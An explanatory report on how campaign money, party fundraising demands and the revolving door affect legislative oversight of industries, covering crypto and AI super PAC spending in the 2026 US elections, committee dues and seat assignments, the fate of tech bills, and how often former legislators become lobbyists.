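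People who get through these steps are not necessarily worse at the job. Research on all 50 state legislatures, summarised by the Center for Effective Lawmaking, found that lawyers were the only occupational group that seemed better than their colleagues at advancing bills. In another study, described by PsyPost, effective lawmakers reached Congress more often because more of them chose to run, but their effectiveness did not help them win the primary or the general election. Oversight also involves more than passing bills. A committee that questions an AI company needs members who can tell a good technical answer from an evasive one, and early fundraising does not select for that skill.

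### Legislators who once worked for interest groups

An interest group can also gain an ally in the legislature when one of its former employees wins a seat. In *Reverse Revolving Doors*, Alquézar-Yus and Amer-Mestre (2024) matched the CVs of members of the European Parliament with the European Union's register of lobbying organisations. They found that 28% of the members who served between 2004 and 2019 had previously worked for an interest group. These earlier jobs ranged from a few months at a regional charity to senior posts at lobbying firms.

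Legislators seek out people who agree with them, so counting how often members who once worked for interest groups vote with their colleagues can't show whether they influence them. Most of the Parliament's large political groups avoid this problem by seating their ordinary members in alphabetical order, which leaves a member little choice of neighbour. Alquézar-Yus and Amer-Mestre compared votes that concerned the neighbour's old employer with votes that did not. If former interest-group staff were simply more persuasive than other people, they would sway their neighbours on both.

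Members voted the same way as their neighbours about 70% of the time. When the neighbours all came from interest groups and the vote concerned those groups' business, agreement was 1.7 percentage points higher, a relative increase of 2.4 per cent. The researchers found no clear effect on other votes. The effect was strongest on the EU budget, at 3.9 points. It disappeared in close votes, where parties watch their members more carefully, and faded to zero after the neighbours had sat together for about three and a half years.

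So former insiders probably enlarge majorities more than they change outcomes. The effect also came only from groups with small lobbying budgets, below about €1 million a year, and from groups outside heavily regulated fields. The researchers counted information technology as a regulated field, so their results are not evidence that former employees of technology companies sway the people who sit beside them. The results also don't cover how these members themselves vote or what they do in committee, which may matter more.

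### How crypto and AI companies entered American elections

Cryptocurrency and AI companies have recently tried, on a much larger scale, to influence who oversees them. They do this through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them.

Fairshake is the crypto industry's main campaign spending network. According to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, it builds up a very large fund, spends some of it to punish candidates who want rules the industry dislikes, and gives the rest to allies and possible allies in both parties. In 2024 its most prominent target was Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Brown lost, and Fairshake claimed credit. Brian Armstrong, who runs the crypto exchange Coinbase, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career".

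AI investors and companies copied the method but had different goals. Leading the Future, the larger of their two main networks, started in August 2025. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The network supports light regulation and a single national law that would override state AI laws (preemption).

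Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and is backed by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Each network has one arm for Republicans and one for Democrats. The two networks' positions are closer than their advertising suggests. Both accept some rules for AI and want to protect children online, and they disagree mainly over preemption, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

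The totals these groups announce are larger than those in official records. In April 2026 Leading the Future said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). In June OpenSecrets, which compiles federal filings, counted more than $75 million raised and $23.5 million spent (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026). The larger figure may include pledges not yet paid, or money raised by groups that file elsewhere.

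Public First is harder to check because a related nonprofit, Public First Action, does not disclose its donors. Anthropic itself announced that it gave the nonprofit $20 million in February, and it stipulated that the nonprofit could not spend the money on elections.

Spending is easier to measure than fundraising because super PACs have to report it. The writer Molly White's tracker of these reports shows that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) puts crypto's spending at $170 million. The two industries' combined spending was about $250 million for one set of elections.

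### The primary in New York's 12th district

The biggest fight between the AI networks was over Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York state assembly who helped write the RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety, and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge, using federal records, puts their combined spending at $21.3 million, about $2 million less than Stan's total. The two counts may cover different committees or end on different dates. By Sledge's figures, the race accounted for 42% of the two networks' spending on primaries.

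In June 2026 Bores came second to Micah Lasher. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so the result does not clearly show that the industry removed a lawmaker who had regulated it. Bores's side spent nearly twice as much as his opponents and still lost. Leading the Future did not celebrate, which one critic quoted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) took as a sign that it knew it had not caused the defeat.

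Many voters may not have been thinking about AI. Fortune (2026) cites a survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues, although it had risen faster than any other. The networks often avoid the subject in their own advertising. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that an arm of Leading the Future spent about $372,000 in Texas on an advertisement that praised Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for the House, as a "MAGA warrior". The advertisement did not explicitly mention AI, so voters could not learn from it what its sponsors wanted from Gober. He won the nomination.

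### The November 2026 results

After the elections, a Fairshake spokesman said the network had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White's count is nearly the same, at 84 of 92, but she separates the races by how close they were. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the clear or likely favourites, and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went to candidates who lost.

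The crypto industry's costliest loss was in Ohio, where Brown ran again in 2026 for a different Senate seat. The industry spent $64 million to stop him, but he won. In Wisconsin, Bryan Steil, who chaired the House subcommittee on digital assets, lost his seat despite $1.9 million in crypto money. Fairshake won one competitive race in November, in Nebraska. It spent almost $13.5 million there against Dan Osborn, who was challenging Senator Pete Ricketts, a member of the Banking Committee.

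The AI groups mostly stayed out of close contests in the autumn. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, most of it on safe seats. But several AI groups had spent money supporting candidates who faced a close race in November, some of it during the primaries. The results below come mainly from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

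| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st district | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary; Guardrails Alliance, which wants stricter AI rules, $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado 8th district | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
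| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in his primary | Ricketts won |
| Alabama 2nd district | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Marques lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |

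The South Carolina figure is Stan's. White's is lower, at nearly $4.1 million. Leading the Future backed the losing candidate both times, while Public First got the results it wanted in Colorado and Nebraska.

Most of the losing candidates in this table are Republicans, as are most of the losing candidates crypto backed. Democrats won control of Congress that night (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), so a group that had backed Republicans in close races would probably have done badly whatever it spent. Brown's two elections fit this explanation. Crypto money was spent against him both times, and he lost in a good year for Republicans and won in a good year for Democrats.

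On the same day, however, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Graham's opponent was calling her "Data Center Darline", so some voters had a reason to dislike her that the advertising may have strengthened.

### Whether money picks winners or follows them

Fairshake's record in safe races provides almost no evidence that it influences voters. If favourites in such races win 97% of the time, whoever donates, Fairshake would win about 72 of its 74 races without affecting any of them. It still has a good reason to spend there, since a member who would have won anyway may be grateful. White calls this the "back the winners" strategy. She found a similar pattern in 2024 in the endorsements of Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group with links to Coinbase. Of the candidates it endorsed, 82% already had at least a 75% chance of winning.

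The 18 competitive races are more informative, but there are too few of them. If the money had no effect and each race was a coin toss, Fairshake would win nine on average, and ten or more about 41% of the time. Its ten wins are therefore about what we would expect if the money did nothing. They would also fit with the money helping somewhat, if Fairshake chose races in which its candidates started behind. The results alone don't show which explanation is right. A better test would compare these races with equally close ones in which no industry spent anything.

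Economists have looked for events that change a candidate's support but are otherwise unrelated to her chances of winning. Marco Battaglini and co-authors used the deaths of top donors, since if a candidate does worse after such a death, the loss of the donor is the likely cause. They found that these candidates were less likely to win later elections. The size of the donor's own contributions did not explain this. Prominent donors mattered more, apparently because they brought in other donors and contacts.

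This is good evidence that donors help to decide who wins, but it doesn't apply easily to super PACs. A rich friend who introduces a candidate to other rich friends early on helps in the same way that the lawyers in Bonica's study help each other. A super PAC usually buys advertisements about someone who already has a campaign. On this evidence, I expect an industry to have more influence over who becomes a serious candidate than over who wins the general election.

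The primaries fit that expectation only loosely. Crypto super PACs spent $48.5 million in competitive primaries and run-offs, and $30.8 million of it, or 64%, backed winners. Their failures included spending $10.3 million to keep Juliana Stratton of Illinois from winning the Democratic nomination for the Senate. She won both the primary and the seat. Stratton and Brown will now help to oversee an industry that tried to defeat them.

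### Lawmakers who were never targeted

A super PAC may change policy most in races where it spends nothing. Suppose a group has $10 million, enough to attack one senator seriously. If 20 senators each fear being the target and drop an amendment the group dislikes, the group has blocked 20 amendments without spending anything. An analysis of election results would not detect this influence. Leading the Future had $31 million on hand in July, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), and lawmakers considering an AI bill know that it ended the elections with just over $20 million.

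Deterrence of this kind is plausible but very hard to measure, because a bill that nobody introduces leaves no record. One approach would be to compare members in vulnerable and secure seats who had criticised crypto before Brown's defeat in 2024. If the vulnerable members went quiet afterwards and the secure ones did not, fear would be the obvious explanation. Members who are safe in a general election can still fear a primary, so the secure group would have to include only those at little risk in either.

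So far the evidence consists of individual cases, and they point in different directions. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, wrote an AI transparency bill that the White House pressed him to drop. He attacked AI super PACs by name in his campaign for the state senate and won. The crypto industry supported Shomari Figures of Alabama in 2024 and opposed him in 2026, but he kept his seat. On the other hand, Fairshake's claim to have beaten Brown went largely unchallenged for two years, which gave members of Congress reason to be careful even if they only partly believed it.

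White thinks lawmakers now have much less reason to be afraid, because so much of the industry's money went to candidates who lost. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October, before the votes were in, that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But a member deciding whether to sponsor an AI bill only needs to know whether someone might spend several million dollars against her in the next primary. Bores's defeat showed that this could happen, even if the money did not decide the race.

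## How fundraising and party leaders direct lawmakers' work

Members of the US House face election every two years and keep raising money after they win. Most hold safe seats, but their parties want them to raise money for the few competitive races. Established incumbents raise money most easily and need it least. Party leaders therefore reward members who raise money and pass it on, as the political scientist Michael Kistner explains in Grossmann's *Legislators are raising money instead of making policy* (2026). The biggest reward is promotion, including seats on the committees that oversee major industries.

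### Hours on the phone

Federal law bars members from making fundraising calls in their offices, so both parties run call centres a few blocks from the Capitol. David Jolly, then a Republican congressman from Florida, told CBS News in *Are members of Congress becoming telemarketers?* that committees never work through lunch because members use that time to raise money, and that members return to the phones between the afternoon and evening votes. Party leaders have also shortened the working week to leave more time for fundraising, according to *Another Look at the Price of Power*, a report by Minkin, Beckel and Ni (2025) for the reform group Issue One.

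Estimates of how much time lawmakers spend on fundraising differ a lot. The Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee (DCCC), the party's campaign arm for House elections, drew up a model day with four hours of calls to possible donors and two hours of committee or floor work, according to LSE (2016). Kistner cites leaked documents in which both parties told new members to set aside about 40% of the week, or 15 to 16 hours. But in a survey of 25 House members, respondents put political and campaign work at 17% of their time in Washington and legislative work at 35%, as Associations Now's *Study* (2013) reports. The leaked documents describe what the parties want, while the survey relies on what a few members were willing to admit. The actual share for most members is probably somewhere in between.

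Members call wealthy individuals to ask for money, and also ask companies, trade unions and other groups with business before Congress. Lobbyists help by collecting contributions from several donors and delivering them together, which campaigners call bundling. *DCCC Sets Lobbyist Cash Record as Dems Campaign on Affordability* (Shaw, 2026) reports that lobbyists bundled $4.1 million for the DCCC in February 2026, a record for a single month. Some of these lobbyists worked for firms that represent drug companies, insurers and corporate landlords.

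Lawmakers who refuse company money can end up spending even more time on fundraising. More Democratic candidates pledged in 2026 to turn down donations from corporate PACs, so they have to raise the same sums from individuals. Political Wire (2026), citing the news site NOTUS, quotes one House Democrat who complained of having to choose between committee meetings and donors.

### What the hours cost

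Staff can write a bill or read an agency's documents, but members usually have to raise money themselves, as Torres-Spelliscy (2018) points out in *Time Suck*. Fundraising therefore takes time from work that only members can do, such as questioning witnesses and bargaining with colleagues. State legislators skip committee hearings to attend fundraising events, according to Kistner's *Paying for the Party*.

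Kistner studied two reforms that could give legislators back some of the time they spend fundraising. About half of the state legislatures ban fundraising while they are in session, and a few states pay for the campaigns of candidates who agree to stop raising private money. He used difference-in-differences comparisons to estimate how the number of major laws changed when a state adopted or dropped one of these rules. To identify major laws, he trained a computer model on those the Associated Press had reported between 2000 and 2018, and it classified about a quarter of all laws as major. Session bans raised the number of major laws by about 20%, and public funding raised it by about 10%. For comparison, divided government, in which one party does not control both the legislature and the governor's office, lowers it by about 20%.

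Kistner's study is the best available evidence that fundraising takes time from legislators' main work, but it has weaknesses. Connecticut, his main example, adopted public funding after its governor was caught taking favours from state contractors, and the scandal may have prompted other laws as well. A ban on fundraising during the legislative session saves time, but it also stops the fundraising events where lobbyists hand out cheques, which Kistner says half or more of a state's legislators may hold before big votes. He also thinks the effect might be smaller in Congress, where party leaders do more of the important policy work themselves. Finally, he counted only laws, and nobody has yet measured as carefully how much fundraising reduces the number of hearings or letters to agencies.

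In *A Time to Make Laws and a Time to Fundraise?*, Hoffman and Lyons (2016) found that legislators in states with higher salaries spent more time raising money, mostly for their own campaigns, and less time on legislation. They used confidential surveys from 1995 and 2002, with about 6,300 responses. One explanation is that legislators have more reason to keep a better-paid job. The states differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that salaries were the cause, but it suggests that higher pay, which seems to attract moderates, may also lead legislators to spend less time on legislation.

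### What donors get

The effect of a donation is hard to measure because donors tend to give to politicians who already agree with them. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, uses an experiment to avoid this problem. A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members who lived in their districts and had donated to campaigns. It told a random selection of offices that the visitors were donors, and told the others only that they were constituents. Senior policymakers, meaning members of Congress and their top aides, made themselves available three to four times as often when the office knew that the visitors were donors.

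Because the offices that heard about the donations were chosen at random, the difference can't come from the visitors' views or where they lived. But the experiment involved one organisation and measured meetings, not their outcomes. An office might also take a donation as a sign that someone is politically active and worth keeping happy for other reasons.

Companies seem to value this access, but few of them donate to get it. Fouirnaies and Hall (2018), in *How Do Interest Groups Seek Access to Committees?*, report that about 95% of publicly traded American firms have never contributed to a political campaign. Groups that do give choose their recipients carefully. Fouirnaies and Hall followed individual legislators in all 99 state legislative chambers as they changed committees. When a legislator joined a committee, contributions rose from the interests that the committee dealt with. The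 legislator had the same voters and much the same opinions as before, so the new post is the most likely reason for the increase. They also found that interest groups court legislators with power over procedure, who can help or harm a bill on almost any subject.

When a party loses many seats in an election, it also loses places on committees, and some of its members have to give theirs up. *Money in Exile* (Powell and Grimmer, 2014) uses these removals to test whether donations depend on committee places, because the members did not choose to leave. Industries that the committee regulated cut their contributions to the members who had lost their places. A company that was mainly trying to elect people who shared its views would have had no reason to cut them.

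### Why money rarely shows up in votes

Researchers have mostly failed to find that access changes votes. Most political scientists used to think it obvious that donations do not influence policymakers, according to *How Campaign Money Facilitates Access to Policymakers* (American Journal of Political Science, 2015). Kistner points to reviews by Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder, who tallied earlier studies of contributions and votes and found the results too mixed to settle the question. He thinks some newer, better-designed work does show a degree of influence.

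These findings may both be true because donors can influence a bill before the recorded vote. Suppose a committee is working on a bill that would fine technology companies up to $50 million for a violation. A company's donors meet with the chairman and persuade him to lower the maximum to $5 million, and the committee then approves the bill unanimously. A researcher who studied the votes would find that members who took the company's money voted the same way as those who did not. If the chairman never scheduled the bill, there would be no votes to study.

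The political scientist Lynda Powell asked 2,982 state legislators how far campaign contributions determined the content and passage of bills in their chambers. They reported considerable influence in some of the 99 chambers and very little in others, according to her article in Good Authority, *How money talks in state legislatures*. These are opinions, and legislators may blame money for defeats that had other causes, but they could see better than outsiders how the bills changed.

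Alternatively, the meetings may achieve little. American campaigns cost about $22 billion in a recent election cycle, which Battaglini and co-authors describe as a small fraction of federal spending. If a few thousand dollars reliably improved a law for a company, far more than 5% of listed companies would presumably pay. On this view, members listen to donors and then do what they would have done anyway. Kalla and Broockman's result and the shortage of evidence from votes fit both explanations. Studies of how bills change in committee could distinguish between them, but researchers have done far fewer of these.

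### Party dues and committee posts

Members of Congress have to raise money, known as party dues, for their party's campaign committee, and the amount rises with their rank. They can transfer unlimited amounts from their own campaigns, or give from a leadership PAC, a separate committee that politicians use to support colleagues. They can also hold joint fundraising events, or phone donors and ask them to give directly to the party. Public records don't show these calls. Paul Mitchell, a former Republican congressman from Michigan, said he had raised nearly $800,000 for his party in two and a half years, but the filings from his campaign and his leadership PAC showed none of it.

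The DCCC expects the top Democrats on the four most powerful House committees to raise $1.86 million each for the 2025–26 election cycle, according to Issue One's *Alarm Bells about the Price of Power in Congress Ring Louder*. The committees are Appropriations, Energy and Commerce, Financial Services, and Ways and Means, which writes tax law. If the average gift were $1,000 and one call in five succeeded, raising that sum would take 9,300 calls, or about 90 a week for two years. The target was $1.5 million in 2013–14, and prices have since risen by more than a third, so it has fallen slightly in real terms, although Issue One describes the demands as soaring. The Republican Party's current amounts are not public. In 2017 Ken Buck, then a Republican congressman, wrote that the party expected $1.2 million from the chairs of the same committees.

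Some members pay far more than the party asks. Brett Guthrie of Kentucky sent the Republican campaign committee more than $2.5 million in 2023 and 2024, or 53% of his campaign's spending. Minkin and colleagues found that the typical share for senior members of the four committees was about one-sixth. Guthrie then beat Bob Latta of Ohio to become chairman of Energy and Commerce, which handles much of the House's technology legislation.

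By the beginning of April 2026, House Democrats had paid an average of 47% of the dues they owed their party's campaign committee for the cycle, and nearly 30 members outside battleground districts had paid none, according to Axios' *These are the House Dems who are — and aren't — paying their DCCC* (2026). Their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had paid more than $4.6 million, over four times his target. Members whom the party considers vulnerable don't have to pay because they need the money for their own races, according to NOTUS's *How Redistricting Squeezed House Democrats' Fundraising*.

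Critics say that parties sell committee seats. In 2022 the conservative House Freedom Caucus warned new Republicans that leaders would hold unpaid party dues against them when assigning seats. One early precedent is from 1978, when Henry Waxman, a Democrat in only his second term, gave $24,000 to colleagues on the commerce committee and became chairman of its health subcommittee ahead of more senior members.

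Rothenberg and Wu, in *At What Price?*, tested whether House members who gave more to their party and colleagues in one term held more valuable posts in the next. They used data from 2003 to 2022 and allowed for seniority, loyalty in votes and several other factors. Members who had given ten times as much had 18% higher odds of holding a valuable post. That is a modest difference, equivalent to a chance of about 12% instead of 10%. The link was stronger for leading a committee (13% instead of 10%) and much stronger for the party leadership (28% instead of 10%).

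Earlier research by Eric Heberlig and Bruce Larson found that the value of a member's donations depended on circumstances such as whether the party held the majority. Rothenberg and Wu found that these circumstances no longer mattered. They also found a clearer link between donations and good posts among Republicans than among Democrats, and a cycle in which members with good posts attract more donations and pass more of them on. Leaked Democratic records showed, however, that only 15% of members had paid their dues in full, and that doing so made no clear difference to later promotion. Members who had raised more for the party's candidates in winnable seats tended to rise. Democrats therefore seem to reward fundraising more than they punish unpaid dues, and "selling seats" is too strong a description because so many members keep their seats without paying in full.

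Even a modest preference for fundraisers affects who conducts oversight. Kistner found that parties sometimes pass over senior and productive legislators for those who raise more money. He also found fewer women and fewer Black and Hispanic legislators among chairs and leaders in states where fundraising counts for more in promotion. These legislators have less wealthy professional contacts and districts on average, which makes it harder for them to raise money.

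### How leaders decide what gets a vote

In the House, the Speaker and the Rules Committee decide which bills reach the floor and whether members may propose changes. Members can force a vote on a bill if 218 of them sign a petition, but this rarely happens. In the Senate, the majority leader decides which bills to call up, and most bills need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. A contested bill can take a week or more, which delays other bills.

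An industry that wants to stop a bill can therefore concentrate on a few people, who are also expected to raise the most money. In 2022, the Speaker's target was $31 million over two years, according to internal Democratic documents. This fits Fouirnaies and Hall's finding about procedural power, since a donation to a leader may be useful whatever bill comes up.

Close contests for control of Congress increase the parties' demand for money. Control of the House changed hands four times in the elections from 2006 to 2022. When a few seats decide which party appoints every committee chair, each extra dollar in a close race is worth more to the party. The political scientist Frances Lee has argued that members with an insecure majority expect their leaders to be good at raising money and communicating a message. Kistner's research on the states supports the link between competition and fundraising.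 In Alabama, the share of legislators who gave substantial sums to their party rose from about 15% to about half as Republicans fought to take over the legislature in 2010, and giving declined once it was clear they would keep control.

Competition for the majority also gives leaders reasons unrelated to donors for blocking bills. A vote that splits the party, or forces members in close races to take an unpopular position, could cost the party the majority. It is therefore hard for outsiders to tell whether a leader blocked a bill to protect vulnerable colleagues or to protect a company.

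### The American Innovation and Choice Online Act

The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have stopped the largest online platforms, such as Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, from favouring their own products over those of businesses that rely on the platforms to reach customers. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Chuck Grassley, a Republican, sponsored it in the Senate. In January 2022 the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by 16 votes to 6, with five Republicans in favour. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, never brought it to the floor, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2023.

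The companies campaigned hard against the bill, and they needed only to prevent a floor vote. Industry influence is a reasonable explanation for why the vote never happened, but there are several others. Democrats held 50 Senate seats, so the bill needed at least ten Republican votes. Klobuchar said it had the votes, and Schumer said it did not. Some Democrats wanted changes because they thought the bill would make it harder for platforms to remove hate speech. Schumer was also trying to pass a large climate and health law and confirm judges before elections that he expected to be close, and a failed antitrust vote would have wasted time.

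Leaders keep private lists of how each senator intends to vote, and Schumer's list for the summer of 2022 is not public. If it showed 60 supporters, his explanation that the bill lacked the votes would be wrong, and the case for industry influence would be much stronger. If it showed 52, the bill would have failed regardless of donations, although lobbying might still explain why it had only 52 supporters.

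### The Kids Online Safety Act

The Kids Online Safety Act got much further under the same majority leader. Its central provision is a duty of care, which would require online platforms to take reasonable steps to protect children from harms such as eating disorders and sexual exploitation. Schumer scheduled it in July 2024, and the Senate passed it 91 to 3. A trade association whose members include Meta and Google opposed it. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, did not bring it to the floor, and it lapsed in January 2025.

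In June 2026 the House passed a package on children's safety by 267 votes to 117, but without the duty of care (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). Richard Blumenthal, the bill's main Democratic sponsor, had already called the House's version "dead in the Senate" (MediaPost, 2026, *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill*). A Senate committee unanimously approved the senators' version on 5 August, sending it towards the Senate floor (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). The two chambers must settle their differences before January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse again.

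The House's text came from Guthrie's committee, which attracts more lobbying than any other House committee. By Rothenberg and Wu's count, interest groups spent $1.95 billion in 2021 and 2022 on lobbying about subjects it handles, more than twice the figure for the next committee, though a large part of that concerned health and energy. The duty of care was removed in committee, and studies of votes miss changes of that kind. The June vote is also an imperfect measure of support for regulating technology companies, since some of the 117 opponents may have wanted a stronger bill.

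Companies are not the only opponents of the duty of care. Civil liberties groups fear that officials would use it to press platforms to remove lawful material, for example about gender and sexuality, and some conservatives fear the same for posts against abortion. Courts have blocked several state laws on children's online safety on free speech grounds, so House Republicans could sincerely prefer a weaker law that would survive in court. Johnson had raised free speech concerns about the earlier version.

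Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) shows that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, attended a meeting in March in the office of John Thune, the Senate majority leader. Few constituents get that kind of access. There is no public account of what the two men discussed. The committee still approved the stronger bill in August, but Thune controls whether it gets a floor vote.

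Public attention better explains why Schumer called up the Kids Online Safety Act but not the antitrust bill. Donations from the technology industry can't explain it alone, since many of the same companies opposed both. Parents whose children had died campaigned for the children's bill, and few senators wanted to vote against them, while the antitrust bill had no comparable group behind it. The industry more plausibly influenced the wording of the children's bill, because voters who want Congress to protect children may not know what a duty of care is.

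### Where politicians don't raise their own money

Public campaign funding removes much of the need for lawmakers to phone donors. Kistner found that after Connecticut introduced it, incumbents joined the programme and stopped raising money to give to their parties. Party leaders there still control the legislative timetable, but they have one less reason to promote legislators who are good at raising money.

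Lawmakers depend even more on party leaders in countries with strong party lists than they do in the United States. In elections to Spain's lower house, people vote for a list of candidates whose order the party has fixed, so party leaders decide whether a deputy is high enough on the list to win a seat. Spanish parties get much of their income from the state, so deputies have little reason to spend time calling donors. A company that persuades the leaders can expect their deputies to follow, and it does not have to contribute to anyone's campaign.

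## Who becomes a lobbyist and what clients pay for

Lobbying firms are keenest to hire the legislators whom donors court most. In the United States, party leaders, committee chairs and members of the tax and spending committees are the most likely to register as lobbyists after leaving office. Published estimates of the share of former legislators who do so range from about 12% to 59%, mostly because researchers counted different people over different periods.

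### How many former legislators lobby

In *Congressional Revolving Doors*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, Brad White (2005) found that 43% of the members who left Congress between 1998 and 2004 (86 of 198) had become registered lobbyists. The rate was 50% for senators and 42% for House members. These figures exclude members who were not free to lobby, such as those who had died in office, moved to the other chamber, taken a job in the executive branch or gone to prison.

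*Who Walks Through the Revolving Door?*, by Lazarus, McKay and Herbel, found lower rates over a much longer period. Of the members who left Congress between 1976 and 2012, 25% of 1,275 House members and 29% of 254 senators later registered as lobbyists. Few of those who left in the 1970s or 1980s registered, but some of them probably lobbied without appearing in any record, because before 1995 the law covered only people whose principal purpose was to influence legislation by talking to members of Congress. Among members who left in the 1990s and 2000s, more than a third of House members and more than 40% of senators registered. These rates are close to White's, so the two studies mostly agree once the periods match. The rates were highest for members who left in 2012, at half of House members and 60% of senators.

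State legislators become lobbyists much less often. In *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection*, Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues matched legislators to state lobbying registers and found that about 12% of those who served after 2006 eventually registered as lobbyists. Many state legislatures meet for only part of the year, so their members often have another career to return to, which may explain some of the gap.

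The highest figure, 59%, comes from Public Citizen's *Revolving Congress* (2019), which covers the Congress that ended in January 2019. Of the 44 former members who had already found work outside government and politics, 26 had jobs influencing federal policy. Those 26 make up 23% of the 115 former members counted in July 2019 by Roll Call's *They left Congress. Where are they now?* (2019). Public Citizen counted consultants and trade association staff, whether or not they had registered as lobbyists.

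| Rate | Former legislators counted | What counted as lobbying | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43% | 198 members of Congress free to lobby, left 1998–2004 | Registration | Brad White |
| 25% | 1,275 House members, left 1976–2012 | Registration | Lazarus and colleagues |
| 29% | 254 senators, left 1976–2012 | Registration | Lazarus and colleagues |
| About 12% | State legislators since 2006 | Registration in a state | Fisman and colleagues |
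| 59% | 44 members with new jobs outside government and politics, left around 2019 | Any job influencing federal policy | Public Citizen |

Some well-known comparisons mix these measures. Techdirt's *50% Of 'Retiring' Senators Now Become Lobbyists, Up From 3%* repeats a claim from Mark Leibovich's book *This Town* that 3% of retiring members of Congress became lobbyists in 1974, and 50% of senators and 42% of House members do so "now". The later figures match White's for 1998 to 2004, so they were already old when the book came out in 2013. The 3% dates from a time when far fewer lobbyists had to register. Lobbying by former members has certainly grown, but the comparison exaggerates the increase.

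Any rate for members who left recently is also provisional, because some may still become lobbyists. Of the former members in Lazarus and colleagues' data who became lobbyists, 61% registered in the year they left or the year after, but one waited 27 years.

### The most recent departures

Roll Call's *Where are they now?* (2025) is the latest full count, covering the 84 people who left the House or Senate during or at the end of the Congress that finished in January 2025. By July 2025, 54 had new roles in the public or private sector, 18 seemed to have retired, 6 were running for office, 2 were in prison and 4 had died.

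Only eight people, or about 10%, appear under law, lobbying and consulting in the list of names that Roll Call published with the count. This share is not comparable with the rates above because most of the House members were still in their one-year cooling-off period, and the senators had longer to wait. It is also hard to tell from job titles who lobbies. Larry Bucshon, a former House member from Indiana, became a senior policy adviser at the law firm Holland & Knight, and former senator Kyrsten Sinema became a senior adviser at another, Hogan Lovells. Drew Ferguson of Georgia is listed under the private sector, but he runs government affairs for the carmaker Hyundai.

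A larger group will leave in January 2027. NPR counted 30 members of Congress planning to retire from public office and another 30 running for governor or the Senate, which put departures on pace for a record (Michigan Public, 2025). The members who lost in November 2026 will join them.

### Former members who never register

Tom Daschle, a former Democratic leader in the Senate, joined the law firm Alston & Bird as a policy adviser. The firm's lobbying revenue rose from $2.6 million in 2004 to $6.6 million in 2005. Daschle did not register as a lobbyist until 2016, by which time he had worked for three firms with large lobbying practices. The law did not require him to register if he spent less than a fifth of his time for each client on lobbying, but nobody outside the firms could check whether he stayed under that limit.

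d'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2023), in *Shadow Lobbyists*, looked for people like Daschle in the accounts of lobbying firms. They listed former members of Congress and senior staff who had joined such firms without registering, and compared each firm's reported lobbying revenue before and after they arrived. Revenue rose by between 10% and 20%, and the rise coincided with the person's arrival. The researchers then repeated the exercise with unregistered employees who had never worked in Congress. These hires brought no comparable increase, so extra staff alone can't explain the result.

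Each of these unregistered hires adds about as much revenue as a fairly typical registered lobbyist. If they were obeying the law and were otherwise similar, they should add about a fifth as much. d'Este and colleagues conclude that either they are exceptionally good at the job or many of them do more lobbying than the law allows without registration. A third possibility is that a famous person's name on a firm's website may attract clients even if that person never calls a senator, and the firm's registered lobbyists then do the work.

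Draca (2015) estimated in *Empirical Research on the Revolving Door*, an earlier version of this research, that each additional unregistered former member of Congress at a lobbying firm is associated with roughly 18% to 21% more revenue, about twice the figure for an unregistered former staffer. He named 20 former members who had worked at lobbying firms without registering. Most had joined in 2011 or 2012, after a 2007 law placed new restrictions on registered lobbyists.

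d'Este and colleagues put the total contribution of unregistered people at $149 million, or about 1.8% of the revenue of large lobbying firms. The firms do report that money, so the public record is mainly missing the names of the people who helped to earn it. The estimate leaves out former officials who work directly for companies, think tanks or consultancies that report nothing. Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House, received about $1.6 million from the mortgage company Freddie Mac for what he described as strategic advice that drew on his training as a historian. None of the rates in the table based on registration would include him on the strength of that work.

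### Leaders, chairs and committee members

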